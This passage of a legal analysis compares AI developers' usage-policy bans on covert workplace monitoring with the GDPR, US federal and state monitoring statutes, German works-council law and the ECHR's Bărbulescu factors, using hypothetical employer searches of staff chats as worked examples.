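World Labs' monitoring clause doesn't prohibit searching the Chicago staff's chats. The company's Munich office doesn't extend the GDPR to them, just as the EU companies in HSF Kramer's example don't extend it to the Australian employees. The clause does prohibit searching the Munich staff's chats. The Munich office is an establishment in the EU and managing its employees is part of its activities, so the GDPR applies even though the director is in Chicago. Moving the chats to Singapore or writing Illinois law into the Munich contracts wouldn't change that.

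The company would therefore have to split the request, which would be hard because people in the two offices write to each other. A search limited to the Chicago accounts would still turn up messages from Munich.

Anthropic's privacy clause gives the same two answers, because the GDPR is clearly a privacy law. If only a German labor statute forbids the search, the clause might not apply, since that statute may not count as a privacy law. The general rule wouldn't apply either if "your jurisdiction" meant Chicago. Anthropic would then need its commercial terms or its separate ban on tracking people without consent to prohibit the search.

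If the head office were in Munich instead and a director there gave the same instruction, the GDPR could then cover the Chicago employees too, because the European Data Protection Board applies the establishment test regardless of where the people concerned live. Two employees in Chicago could therefore have different protection under the same clause because one works for a German company and the other for an American one.

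Laws can also conflict. The Board expects a company outside the EU that monitors people in the EU to obey both the GDPR and its own national law, even when the national law requires the processing. If American law required an employer to screen certain messages and the GDPR forbade the screening, the employer would break one law either way. World Labs' clause would forbid the screening because it violates one applicable law, and the clause has no exception for monitoring that another law requires.

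### When the law changes

If Illinois banned secret searches of staff chats in 2027, World Labs' clause would forbid the Chicago search from the day the ban took effect, without any change to its text, and would permit the search again if Illinois later repealed the ban.

This happens because the clause incorporates outside law by reference, much as Anthropic's terms of service incorporate its usage policy. Larkin distinguishes two forms. Static incorporation adopts the outside law as it stands when the drafter writes, as when Congress uses a common-law term with an established meaning. Dynamic incorporation adopts the outside law as others later amend it. A static version of World Labs' clause would ban "monitoring that was unlawful on November 12, 2025", the date of its policy.

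The Lacey Act incorporates foreign law dynamically: it covers wildlife laws that foreign governments adopt after Congress has voted, so a foreign government can in effect widen an American crime. Larkin considers this a serious constitutional problem, since those governments don't answer to American voters. Dorf (2008), in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, argues that the practice can save drafting work and lead to better rules, but that it delegates lawmaking power, and that the delegation becomes more serious as it gets harder to revoke. A developer that bans only unlawful monitoring can revoke its delegation by editing a web page. Until it does, a parliament can widen or narrow the ban by changing its monitoring laws, even if it doesn't know the policy exists.

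World Labs' monitoring clause doesn't specify whether its reference to the law is static or dynamic, but the dynamic reading is much more natural because "unlawful" describes the monitoring at the time the customer does it. A static reading would permit searches that have become illegal since the clause was written and forbid others that have become legal. It would also require the developer to know the old law of every country where it has customers.

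Even when a policy names specific statutes, its scope can change as new laws pass. World Labs defines high-risk uses by reference to the EU AI Act, the Colorado Privacy Act and about a dozen other laws, then adds "other applicable" rules on AI, which could include future laws. The policy doesn't specify whether a reference to a named act includes its later amendments.

Contract lawyers face a related problem when parties choose a country's law and that law changes before they go to court. Rensberger (2023) asks what should happen then in *Choice of Law and Time, Part II*. For a surveillance clause, the relevant law could be the law in force when the developer wrote the policy, when the customer accepted it, when the monitoring took place or when the developer reviewed the monitoring.

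The majority in the lobster case applied Honduran law as it stood on the date of the conduct. A Honduran court annulled the size limit for lobsters in 2001, after the trial, but the Eleventh Circuit held that later changes couldn't make the earlier shipments legal. On the same approach, whether an employer broke the clause by searching messages depends on whether a ban was in force at the time. A search made during the ban is still a breach if the country later repeals it, and a search made the week before the ban is not a breach.

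A court ruling causes more trouble than a repeal, because a court may decide that a rule was never valid. Fay believed that the size limit had never been valid, but the majority answered that the Honduran court had annulled it only for the future. A developer would face the same dispute if a court struck down a statute that let employers read staff email. An employer that had relied on the statute would say that its searches were lawful at the time, and an employee could reply that the statute had never been law. The developer could add the words "under the law in force at the time of the monitoring" to its clause, but the employer and employee would then disagree about whether a void statute had ever been in force.

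## How does an outright ban on covert monitoring or profiling decide a case?

A standalone clause avoids the dispute over the void statute. Google bans tracking people without their consent, so an employer that searched staff email has to show that the staff agreed, whether or not the law that permitted the search was ever valid. The facts can still be hard to judge, because such a clause has several parts and a change in any of them can reverse the result.

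### The parts of a clause

Suppose a sales manager suspects that a saleswoman is doing a second job during working hours. Without asking her, the manager has an agent go through a month of her chats and badge records and report whom she met and wrote to.

Anthropic's tracking clause forbids this. The act is tracking a person, and the objects are her communications, movements and associations, all of which the clause lists. The qualifier is consent, which she never gave. None of the clause's carve-outs (listed exceptions) applies. The table changes one of these parts at a time.

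| Part that changes | New facts | Effect on the tracking clause |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent summarizes the sales team's chats about a late delivery, including hers | Probably doesn't apply, because the agent isn't following anyone |
| Object | The agent looks only at her monthly sales | Doesn't apply, because the clause doesn't list sales results |
| Qualifier | The manager explains the search to her and she agrees | Doesn't apply if her agreement counts as consent |
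| Carve-out | The agent counts the evening messages of a 60-person department, without names | Doesn't apply, because this is aggregated analysis |

The same change can matter less under another policy. Google's clause covers tracking or monitoring "people" without listing which things about them are covered, so a manager who looks only at sales results has a weaker argument there. OpenAI's rule includes the verbs "aggregate" and "profile", so a company can break it by combining private information it already holds, even if the agent doesn't follow anyone.

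Some clauses also have a purpose requirement. Anthropic's ban on dossiers, for example, covers those compiled to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". If the agent put the saleswoman's chats, expenses and door records into one file, this rule would allow the file if the manager wanted to settle a dispute about her commission, but forbid an identical file if the manager wanted to frighten her out of complaining.

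The word "harm" makes this test less clear, because the manager may plan to dismiss her if the suspicion proves right. If a justified dismissal counts as harm, the rule bans every disciplinary file that an employer assembles with Claude. If only an unjustified one counts, someone has to decide whether the dismissal would be justified before they can tell whether the rule bans the file. Anthropic permits its models to help discipline and dismiss workers as long as a qualified person reviews the result, which favors the narrower meaning. The word "surveil" is broader and could cover almost any file meant to monitor someone.

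Whether Microsoft's ban on predictive profiling applies depends instead on the profiling's effect, even if the employer has good reasons. Outsiders can check an effect more easily than a motive, but the employer may not know what the effect will be when it gives the instruction.

### The owner's permission and the employee's

Anthropic's security rule on tools that intercept communications or monitor devices requires only the system owner's authorization, so an employer can authorize monitoring on laptops it owns. If the saleswoman uses her own phone for work, she is the owner and the employer needs her permission.

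It makes sense for a rule about hacking to require the owner's permission, because the owner is usually the victim of a break-in. Monitoring on a company laptop affects the person who types on it, and the tracking clause requires her permission rather than the owner's.

An employer may have to satisfy both rules for the same software. Suppose it asks Claude to write a program that copies every message typed on company laptops. The security rule permits this because the laptops' owner has agreed. But the surveillance section also forbids building or improving tools for the surveillance it prohibits. Cornelißen (2026) points this out to makers of HR technology and security products in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams. If the program exists to track named employees who haven't agreed, the surveillance section forbids it even though the employer owns the laptops.

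Other rules don't specify whose permission counts. Anthropic forbids collecting private information "without permission", and its examples range from health data to "confidential or proprietary data". Permission would normally come from the patient for health data and from the company for trade secrets. But if a personnel database contains an employee's home address, the employee and the employer could each claim the right to decide. Anthropic's article on agents forbids installing monitoring software "without authorization" and also doesn't say whose authorization is needed.

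Requiring the tracked person's consent doesn't settle every case, because messages involve at least two people. If the saleswoman agrees to the search but the colleague she writes to doesn't, the agent can report on her. If it uses the same messages to work out where the colleague was and whom he saw, it is tracking him without his consent.

### Whether a notice or a signature is consent

A general line in a handbook gives notice at most, which may be enough under Anthropic's rule on scoring people. Neither that rule nor the article on agents specifies what a notification must contain or when it must arrive, so an employer could announce a search the morning after and claim to have notified everyone. The better reading is that notice must come before the monitoring, because people who learn of it afterward have had no chance to object or to take their private conversations elsewhere.

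A signed employment contract is stronger evidence of consent. In ordinary speech, someone who signs a contract with a paragraph on monitoring has agreed to the monitoring. Anthropic's policy doesn't define consent, but one of its carve-outs somewhat supports the employer, because it treats fraud checks and anti-money-laundering screening on a financial account as tracking that people "have agreed to". Few people negotiate those checks, and a customer who refused them would be unlikely to get an account. If accepting a bank's standard terms counts as agreement, an employer can argue that signing its standard contract does too. An employee could reply that losing a job is worse than losing an account, and that people expect their bank to check payments but don't expect their boss to read their chats.

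European regulators would mostly reject the signature as consent. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) interpret the GDPR's definition of consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. An employer has trouble meeting nearly every one of these conditions.

Employees depend on their employer, so the Board thinks it unlikely that they can refuse without fearing or suffering bad consequences. It says staff would feel pressure to accept a request to switch on cameras in the workplace, for example. A refusal may also look like an admission of guilt when the employer is trying to find out who did something wrong. If consent is a non-negotiable part of a contract, the Board presumes that it wasn't freely given, and the employer has to prove otherwise.

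The Board accepts employees' consent only in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew will work in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who does gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. It is hard to imagine a comparable alternative for an employee who doesn't want an agent to read her messages, unless the employer is willing to exclude them.

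Consent must also be specific to a purpose. The Board cites an earlier opinion that describes "IT-security purposes" as usually too vague, and many handbook lines would fail by that standard. The Board adds that a new purpose needs new consent. For example, a cable company that has consent to use viewing habits to suggest films must ask again before letting advertisers use them. Similarly, a saleswoman who agreed to let the company log her account to catch intruders hasn't agreed to let it check whether she has a second job.

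For her consent to be informed, she would need to know at least who wants the data, what kind of data it is, what each use is for, and that she can withdraw her consent. An employer can't hide this information in general terms and conditions. Valid consent to a covert search is close to impossible, because a proper request for consent would reveal the search.

The Board's predecessor, WP29, likewise wrote that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent* describes how the Greek regulator fined the accounting firm PwC for relying on consent to process staff data where consent wasn't appropriate. According to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*, the regulator also objects to having employees declare that the legal basis is appropriate, which shifts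 the employer's burden onto them. A form in which staff confirm that monitoring is reasonable would face the same objection.

A fair objection is that a delivery driver may want the company to record the van's location, because the record could clear her after an accident. A rule that treats her consent as suspect then protects her from pressure she isn't under. The Board answers that the employer can still prove that she consented freely, for instance by letting other drivers refuse and treating them no worse.

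### How "valid consent" brings the law back

When consent is not a valid legal ground for monitoring in the EU, an employer can look for another, such as its legitimate interests. Monitoring can therefore be lawful there even if employees did not consent to it or could not validly do so.

Microsoft's clause on ongoing surveillance requires "valid consent" and accepts no other legal ground. If "valid" means valid under local law, an employer in Munich that has another lawful ground for monitoring its staff will usually still break the clause, even if they sign a consent form. In a country whose law accepts a signed contract as consent, the signature would lift the ban. The clause therefore forbids more in places with stricter legal standards for consent. The word "valid" also brings back the difficulty of choosing between legal systems, because whoever applies the clause has to decide which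 country's standard governs.

The plain word "consent" in Anthropic's and Google's tracking clauses leaves more room for interpretation. A developer could give it its everyday meaning in all countries, so a signature might be enough. Or the developer could use the GDPR's meaning, which would give an employee in Dubai the benefit of a European standard. OpenAI's rule on facial recognition databases points toward the GDPR's meaning because it requires "data subject consent", and "data subject" is the GDPR's term for the person the data is about.

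A developer that did not want the meaning of consent to depend on local law could define it in the policy itself, for example as agreement to a separate request that names the purpose and that the person can refuse without penalty. This would adopt most of the Board's standard, even where the GDPR does not apply. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Microsoft's code contains such a definition.

Practitioners may read a legal test into a ban even when its wording contains none. Cornelißen advises that a feature for analyzing individual employees' communications needs a sound basis in consent or in law. Cornelißen adds that the feature's maker may now have to justify it to the model's developer, as well as to the works council (the elected body that represents staff in German companies) and under the GDPR. Anthropic's tracking clause includes the consent basis but not the legal one. A company that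 relied on its legitimate interests could therefore follow this advice and satisfy the GDPR but still breach the policy.

### What a broad ban catches by accident

Security teams routinely check who logged in, when and from where. If the saleswoman's account signs in from Madrid and ten minutes later from Manila, somebody has probably stolen her password. An agent that notices this has monitored a named person's location and online activities, and probably nobody asked her first. Read literally, Anthropic's tracking clause covers this, and so does Microsoft's clause on persistent tracking, which extends to "any" personal data.

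Fraud checks have the same problem. A finance department that compares taxi receipts with badge records to catch false claims is monitoring people's movements.

Harassment inquiries are harder still. Suppose an employee reports that a colleague has been sending her threatening messages and that she has heard of other victims. She can hand over her own messages, but the company has to search his account to find out whether he threatened anyone else, and he has a strong reason to refuse. A strict consent requirement would then let him block the use of the model in an inquiry meant to protect his coworkers. The company can still have a person read the messages, because the policy restricts only its use of the model, but that takes longer and exposes the staff's other conversations to someone they know.

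A narrower reading would avoid some of these results. To "target or track" a person suggests following someone in particular, whereas a security system checks every account for the same warning signs. That argument covers the routine check but is weaker once an analyst starts looking into one employee. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also says the November revision draws on patterns of misuse the company had observed, including in surveillance. Anthropic therefore probably didn't have password alerts in mind, though a cautious customer has to go by the policy's wording.

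### What carve-outs solve and what they leave open

Anthropic's carve-outs deal with part of the problem. Cornelißen concludes that aggregate analysis with no link to individuals is safe. That is right for a department of sixty, but in a team of three, people may be able to work out who is working late from a count of evening messages, and the policy sets no minimum group size.

The other exceptions fit the workplace less well. The one for agreed tracking gives a financial account as its example, but an expense claim isn't obviously an account, and staff may not have agreed to the check. Daily logging is hard to call "authorized security research". The content moderation exception would plausibly cover removing threats from the company chat. Applying it to a search of everything one man wrote in a year is a stretch, although the harassment inquiry may need that search.

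The ban on using an exempt activity such as journalism "for the purposes prohibited above" is also ambiguous. A reporter who uses Claude to reconstruct a politician's secret meetings is tracking her without her consent. If that counts as a prohibited purpose, the exception for journalism covers almost nothing. The exception is useful only if "purposes" means aims such as intimidation. On that reading, an employer with a protective aim could also expect more leniency, provided its monitoring falls under one of the listed activities.

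The carve-outs also apply only to "this section", the one on surveillance. The privacy section has no carve-outs and forbids collecting health data or non-public contact details without permission. A journalist whose tracking is exempt could still breach that rule by collecting the politician's private phone number.

Other developers' policies give customers fewer explicit exceptions. Microsoft's "limited exception" covers training and evaluating safety systems and testing Microsoft's own services, and doesn't mention fraud checks or internal inquiries. OpenAI's privacy rules have no list of exempt activities, and only chosen partners get exceptions. An employer that uses either company's models for ordinary security checks therefore relies on a sensible reading of the rules, or on the developer not objecting.

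### European bans in worldwide policies

Some standalone clauses began as law. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of uses. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the bans from February 2, 2025 and says each case needs its own assessment. One ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Act's *Recital 44*, the concern is that these systems rest on doubtful science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

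OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each have a similar ban, but they didn't copy all of the EU AI Act's limits. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as a facial image. The words of an email would not normally qualify.

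Suppose a manager in Texas asks a model whether an employee's emails sound angry. The European ban would not normally apply, because of the location and because the model is reading text. OpenAI's rule forbids any "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace", so its wording covers the request. Anthropic's ban covers techniques for inferring emotions in any setting, though a customer could argue that one question about tone doesn't "build or support" such a technique. Microsoft's ban covers inferences from physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, and its examples include faces and speech patterns, so the emails may fall outside it.

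Microsoft's version is stricter in a different way, because it makes no exception for safety. The Act, OpenAI and Anthropic all make one, which could cover a construction company that wants a camera to watch a crane operator's face for signs of panic.

A usage policy that copies a legal ban also avoids some of the questions lawyers ask about the original. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the Act covers a system whose main function is something else, such as a meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions. That uncertainty matters less under OpenAI's policy, which restricts what customers do with the service. A manager who asks the transcriber which colleague seemed resentful is inferring an emotion, whatever the product's main function.

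Article 5 also bans sorting people by biometric data to infer, among other things, their trade union membership. Anthropic and Microsoft both repeat this ban, but only Microsoft keeps the exceptions for labeling lawfully acquired datasets and for law enforcement. Either version would stop a company from using faces or voices to guess who supports a union, but neither covers guesses based on chat messages.

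Microsoft's ban on crime prediction is closer than OpenAI's to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. That text bans assessing people's risk of committing crimes based solely on profiling or personality traits, but exempts systems that help humans use objective, verifiable facts to assess whether someone was involved in a crime. Microsoft includes the exemption almost word for word. OpenAI omits it, but its ban also contains the word "solely", so neither policy should stop an employer from using footage of someone carrying stock out of a warehouse. An employer that tries to identify which warehouse workers have a thief's personality would violate both policies.

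### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI repeats the European bans on a help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*. The page is for customers located or established in the EU and follows the Act's own limits more closely than the general policy, which applies to everyone.

| Subject | Help page on EU law | General usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people | Bans social scores that lead to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Bans evaluating or classifying people by social behavior, personal traits or biometric data |
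| Facial recognition databases | Bans untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras | Bans any such database without the consent of the people in it |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Bans it for law enforcement, with three groups of exceptions | Bans it for everyone and lists no exceptions |
| Union membership | Bans inferring it from biometric data, with an exception for some lawfully acquired datasets | Doesn't mention it, but bans "inferring sensitive attributes" |
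| Emotions at work | Bans inferring them, with medical and safety exceptions | Bans inferring them, with the same exceptions |

The difference is largest for scoring. Suppose a Munich company has a model rate its salespeople on how well they cooperate, and uses the ratings only to decide who needs training. Training is mild treatment and relates to the work, so the ratings don't fit the help page's description of a banned social score. The general policy has no such test, so its classification rule, read literally, forbids the ratings.

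Consent also works differently in the two lists. A company that gets its staff's consent before adding their photographs to a recognition database satisfies the general policy's rule on databases, at least if that consent is valid. The ban described on the help page depends on how the company collected the images of faces, so the page doesn't mention consent for databases.

The help page refers readers to the usage policy for other prohibited activities, so a European customer has to comply with both. The usage policy is stricter for most kinds of monitoring.

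## How much monitoring at work does the law allow in different countries?

What World Labs' ban on unlawful monitoring covers depends on how much local law lets employers do. The saleswoman's manager ordered a secret search of her chats and badge records to find out whether she had a second job. That search is probably legal in most American states and, for now, in India. The company would struggle to justify it in Germany, and it might be a crime in the United Arab Emirates.

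### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on monitoring by private employers. The closest is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), which covers wiretapping and electronic eavesdropping by anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, it is a federal crime to use a machine to capture other people's communications without court approval or one party's prior consent. Offenders face up to five years in prison and fines of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for an organization. Victims can sue for damages.

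An employer can usually avoid this ban by getting consent or by being the provider of the system. Under the consent exception in the U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception*, one party's agreement is enough, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). If the saleswoman agrees, federal law doesn't require her colleague's agreement, but Anthropic's tracking clause would still forbid tracking him. Some states are stricter, such as California, which generally requires every party to a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

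US courts can infer consent if an employee knew about the monitoring and kept using the system, but a vague warning may not be enough. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a company had told a saleswoman that it monitored sales calls, and a supervisor then listened to her tell a friend about a job interview. The Eleventh Circuit held that she had agreed only to the monitoring of sales calls. It added that merely knowing an employer can listen is not consent. A handbook line saying that the company "may monitor its systems" could be challenged on the same ground.

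The provider exception lets a company that runs a communications service intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2021) restricts random monitoring by firms that provide telephone service to the public, but an internal office system is not a public service.

An employer seldom needs either argument to read old messages. Appeals courts have mostly held that interception means catching a message in transit. Reading a stored copy falls under a different part of ECPA, the Stored Communications Act, which exempts access that the service's provider has authorized. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurer suspected one of its agents of disloyalty and searched his email on its own server. The Third Circuit held that the search wasn't an interception and that the insurer, as the provider, could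 authorize it. An AI agent reading last month's chats on a company server is doing much the same thing. The employer's position is less secure if an outside firm hosts the chats. Badge records aren't communications, so ECPA doesn't cover them.

The saleswoman could also sue for invasion of privacy under state law, but she would need to show that she reasonably expected privacy, which can be hard. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim of a man fired over emails to his supervisor, even though the company had repeatedly assured staff that their email was confidential and that it wouldn't fire anyone over it. Employees have done better with personal accounts. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected emails that a woman had sent her lawyer through her own account on a company laptop.

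### State laws that require notice

A few US states require employers to tell staff about monitoring. New York's statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022), covers telephone calls, email and internet use. A private employer must give employees written notice when it hires them, get them to acknowledge it, and post it where staff can see it. The notice must warn staff that the employer may monitor any of their communications at any time, using "any lawful means". This wording is about as vague as the handbook line, so an employer can comply without mentioning AI or a particular search. The handbook line would still not meet the statute's requirements if nobody acknowledged it.

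The Delaware Code's *Employment Practices* lets employers choose between showing an electronic notice on each day that an employee uses company email or internet access and giving a single notice that the employee acknowledges. Both states exempt processes that manage the volume or type of traffic solely for system maintenance or protection, provided they don't target a particular person. That exemption would cover a spam filter, but not an AI agent that reads one saleswoman's messages.

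Connecticut has regulated workplace monitoring since 1998 and rewrote its statute in 2026. Since October 1, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026), employers have had to specify the types of monitoring that may occur and where on their premises, and to post notices in those places. The statute covers any collection of information on the premises about employees' activities or communications, other than by direct observation, so it covers badge records, which New York's list does not mention.

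Connecticut also expressly allows some covert monitoring. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026), an employer may skip the notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law, violating the legal rights of the employer or other staff, or creating a hostile workplace. The monitoring must also be capable of producing evidence of this. People hired since October 1 must receive a plain-language statement about this exception before they start work. Whether the saleswoman's second job violates the company's "legal rights" probably depends on her contract, and a manager's hunch is unlikely to count as reasonable grounds.

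Maine joined these states on July 29, 2026, with penalties of $100 to $500 per violation, according to Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*. Employers must tell staff before surveillance begins and remind them in writing every year. They must also disclose surveillance to applicants during the interview, according to the Maine Department of Labor. Even after notice, employers can't use audiovisual monitoring in a worker's home unless the job requires it, and they can't install tracking apps on a personal phone without the owner's authorization.

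The wording of these statutes affects whether a ban on unlawful monitoring covers monitoring without notice. Delaware bars employers from monitoring "unless" they have given notice, so monitoring without notice is itself unlawful. According to the Maine Legislature, Maine likewise allows surveillance only if the employer informs the employee first. New York instead requires any employer "who monitors" to give notice. An employer there could argue that its monitoring was lawful and only its failure to give notice was illegal, in which case World Labs' ban on "unlawful monitoring" wouldn't apply. World Labs could answer that monitoring in breach of a monitoring statute is unlawful in any ordinary sense, and a developer is unlikely to accept the narrower reading.

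The fines are small. New York and Connecticut fine employers up to $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that, while Delaware fines them $100 per violation. A suspended AI account could cost a large employer more than the state's fine.

### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is the only comprehensive state privacy law that covers employees, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CCPA Employee Data Rulemaking Could Reshape Employer Privacy Compliance in California* (2026). The act originally exempted most employee data. Byte Back's *California Attorney General Announces New CCPA Investigative Sweep of Employers* (2023) reports that the exemption expired on January 1, 2023, after the legislature failed to extend it, and that the attorney general wrote to large employers that July to ask about their compliance.

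The act requires covered employers to tell staff what data they collect and why, and to answer employees' requests to see their data. The collection and use of data must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. An employee's emails and texts count as sensitive information unless the employer is the intended recipient, according to the law-firm guide *CPRA Update*. The act does not generally require consent, so a company that has given proper notice can usually read messages on its own systems without asking.

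New California regulations require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer certain characteristics of employees from systematic observation, according to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*. This duty began on January 1, 2026, and further duties for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions start on January 1, 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The state's privacy agency may also add rules specifically for employee data. Its consultation on whether they are needed closed in May 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *Employee data* (2026).

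In 2025 and 2026, California's legislature considered much broader limits on workplace surveillance than the narrow ones it enacted. *AB 1221* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill to require employers to give 30 days' written notice before using a surveillance tool. The workplace laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2026 contain no such rule. Another surveillance bill was stuck in committee after its author canceled a hearing in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238*. Newsom also vetoed SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act", because of its notice burdens, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

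On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed three laws that bear on monitoring, which the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents as first-in-the-nation protections:

- AB 1331 forbids surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) doesn't restrict monitoring anywhere else.
- AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognize or predict emotions or to collect data from the nervous system. The bill's earlier versions, which CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) sets out, would also have banned inferring that workers were engaging in protected activity. The legislature removed that ban before passing the bill.
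- SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the result and the employee must get a written notice, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The law also forbids using such a system to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights.

SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. The other two take effect on January 1 under California's usual rule, which the law firm Wiley describes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. All three set penalties of up to $500 per violation. None of them would stop the manager from searching the saleswoman's chats, although SB 947 could make it harder to dismiss her based on the agent's report.

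### Data protection law in Germany

A German employer needs a legal basis from the GDPR's closed list before it uses personal data. Employees can rarely consent freely, so an employer usually relies on the needs of the employment contract, a legal duty or its legitimate interests. It must also tell staff what data it uses and for what purpose, and use no more than that purpose requires. Large-scale or systematic monitoring generally requires a written impact assessment first.

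The saleswoman's manager would have trouble meeting each of these requirements. Having software search a month of her messages looks unnecessary, because the company could first ask her about the second job or check her recorded hours. Nobody told her about the search. German law waives the duty to inform in some cases where an organization reuses data it already holds, such as when informing the person would undermine a legal claim, but the employer still needs a legal basis for the search.

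Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules for employment, by statute or collective agreement, which must protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency and monitoring systems. Germany used this power in section 26 of its Federal Data Protection Act. In March 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over livestreamed lessons in Hesse that a national rule doesn't qualify if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. Hesse's rule closely resembled the main sentence of section 26, so German employers now have to be ready to justify their monitoring directly under the GDPR.

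Section 26 also has a stricter rule for investigating crimes. The employer needs documented facts that give reason to suspect the particular employee of a crime at work, and the investigation must be necessary and proportionate. A second job is not usually a crime, though claiming pay for hours spent on it might be fraud.

Germany's Federal Labor Court decided a similar case in 2017. An employer had announced that it would log all internet traffic and use of its systems. It then secretly installed a keylogger, a program that recorded everything a web developer typed and took regular screenshots. The employer dismissed the developer after finding that he had done work for his father's company, among other private activities. The court held the dismissal invalid. The employer couldn't use the logs as evidence because it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it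 began the keylogging. The court also didn't treat the developer's failure to object to the announcement as consent.

Employers can sometimes use evidence from unlawful monitoring in court. In 2023 the same court ruled that footage from a visible camera at a factory gate could be used as evidence of deliberate misconduct, even if the recording had not fully complied with data protection law. An employee can therefore lose her job because of evidence from monitoring that breaches World Labs' clause.

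The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M about €35.3 million. Managers at its Nuremberg service center had recorded details of employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and used some of this in decisions about their jobs.

### The works council

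German employees can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff eligible to vote. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces or uses technology "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

The Federal Labor Court reads "designed to monitor" as covering any technology capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends to do with it. In 2018 the court applied this reading to an ordinary spreadsheet that recorded attendance, and rejected the idea that monitoring must reach some threshold of seriousness. An AI agent with access to chats, email and badge records is therefore clearly covered.

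German works councils don't automatically have a right of co-decision over AI tools. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court considered a company that let its staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see who used it, when or for what, so the court found that the works council had no right of co-decision over ChatGPT as a monitoring tool. The result could have been different if the company had bought business accounts with usage logs.

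A works council can agree to rules for investigations in advance, such as requiring one of its members to attend any search of an employee's mailbox, but it can't waive the GDPR. In December 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a works agreement on moving staff data to the personnel software Workday, that such agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity. National courts can review whether they do.

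The works council represents the staff as a group, so its agreement is not the saleswoman's own consent. An employer with a detailed works agreement could therefore comply with German law and still breach Anthropic's or Google's tracking clause.

### When may an employer in Europe monitor in secret?

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including Germany. It decides whether a country's courts adequately protected the employee's right to respect for private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, rather than judging the employer directly.

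*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned a sales engineer whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. It monitored the account for about a week in July 2007, then confronted him with 45 pages of messages, including some intimate exchanges with his fiancée and his brother, and dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated his rights, because its courts had not established whether he was told in advance that he would be monitored and how extensively.

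The court listed six factors for national courts to weigh:

1. Whether the employer told the employee about the monitoring in advance, and clearly described its nature.
2. How far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results.
3. Whether the employer had legitimate reasons. Reading content requires weightier ones.
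4. Whether a less intrusive method would have worked.
5. What consequences the employee suffered, and whether the employer used the results for its stated purpose.
6. Whether the employee had adequate safeguards, especially against the employer reading content without prior notice.

The court also held that an employer's instructions can't reduce private social life at work to zero. A ban on personal messages therefore doesn't entitle the employer to read whatever messages staff send anyway.

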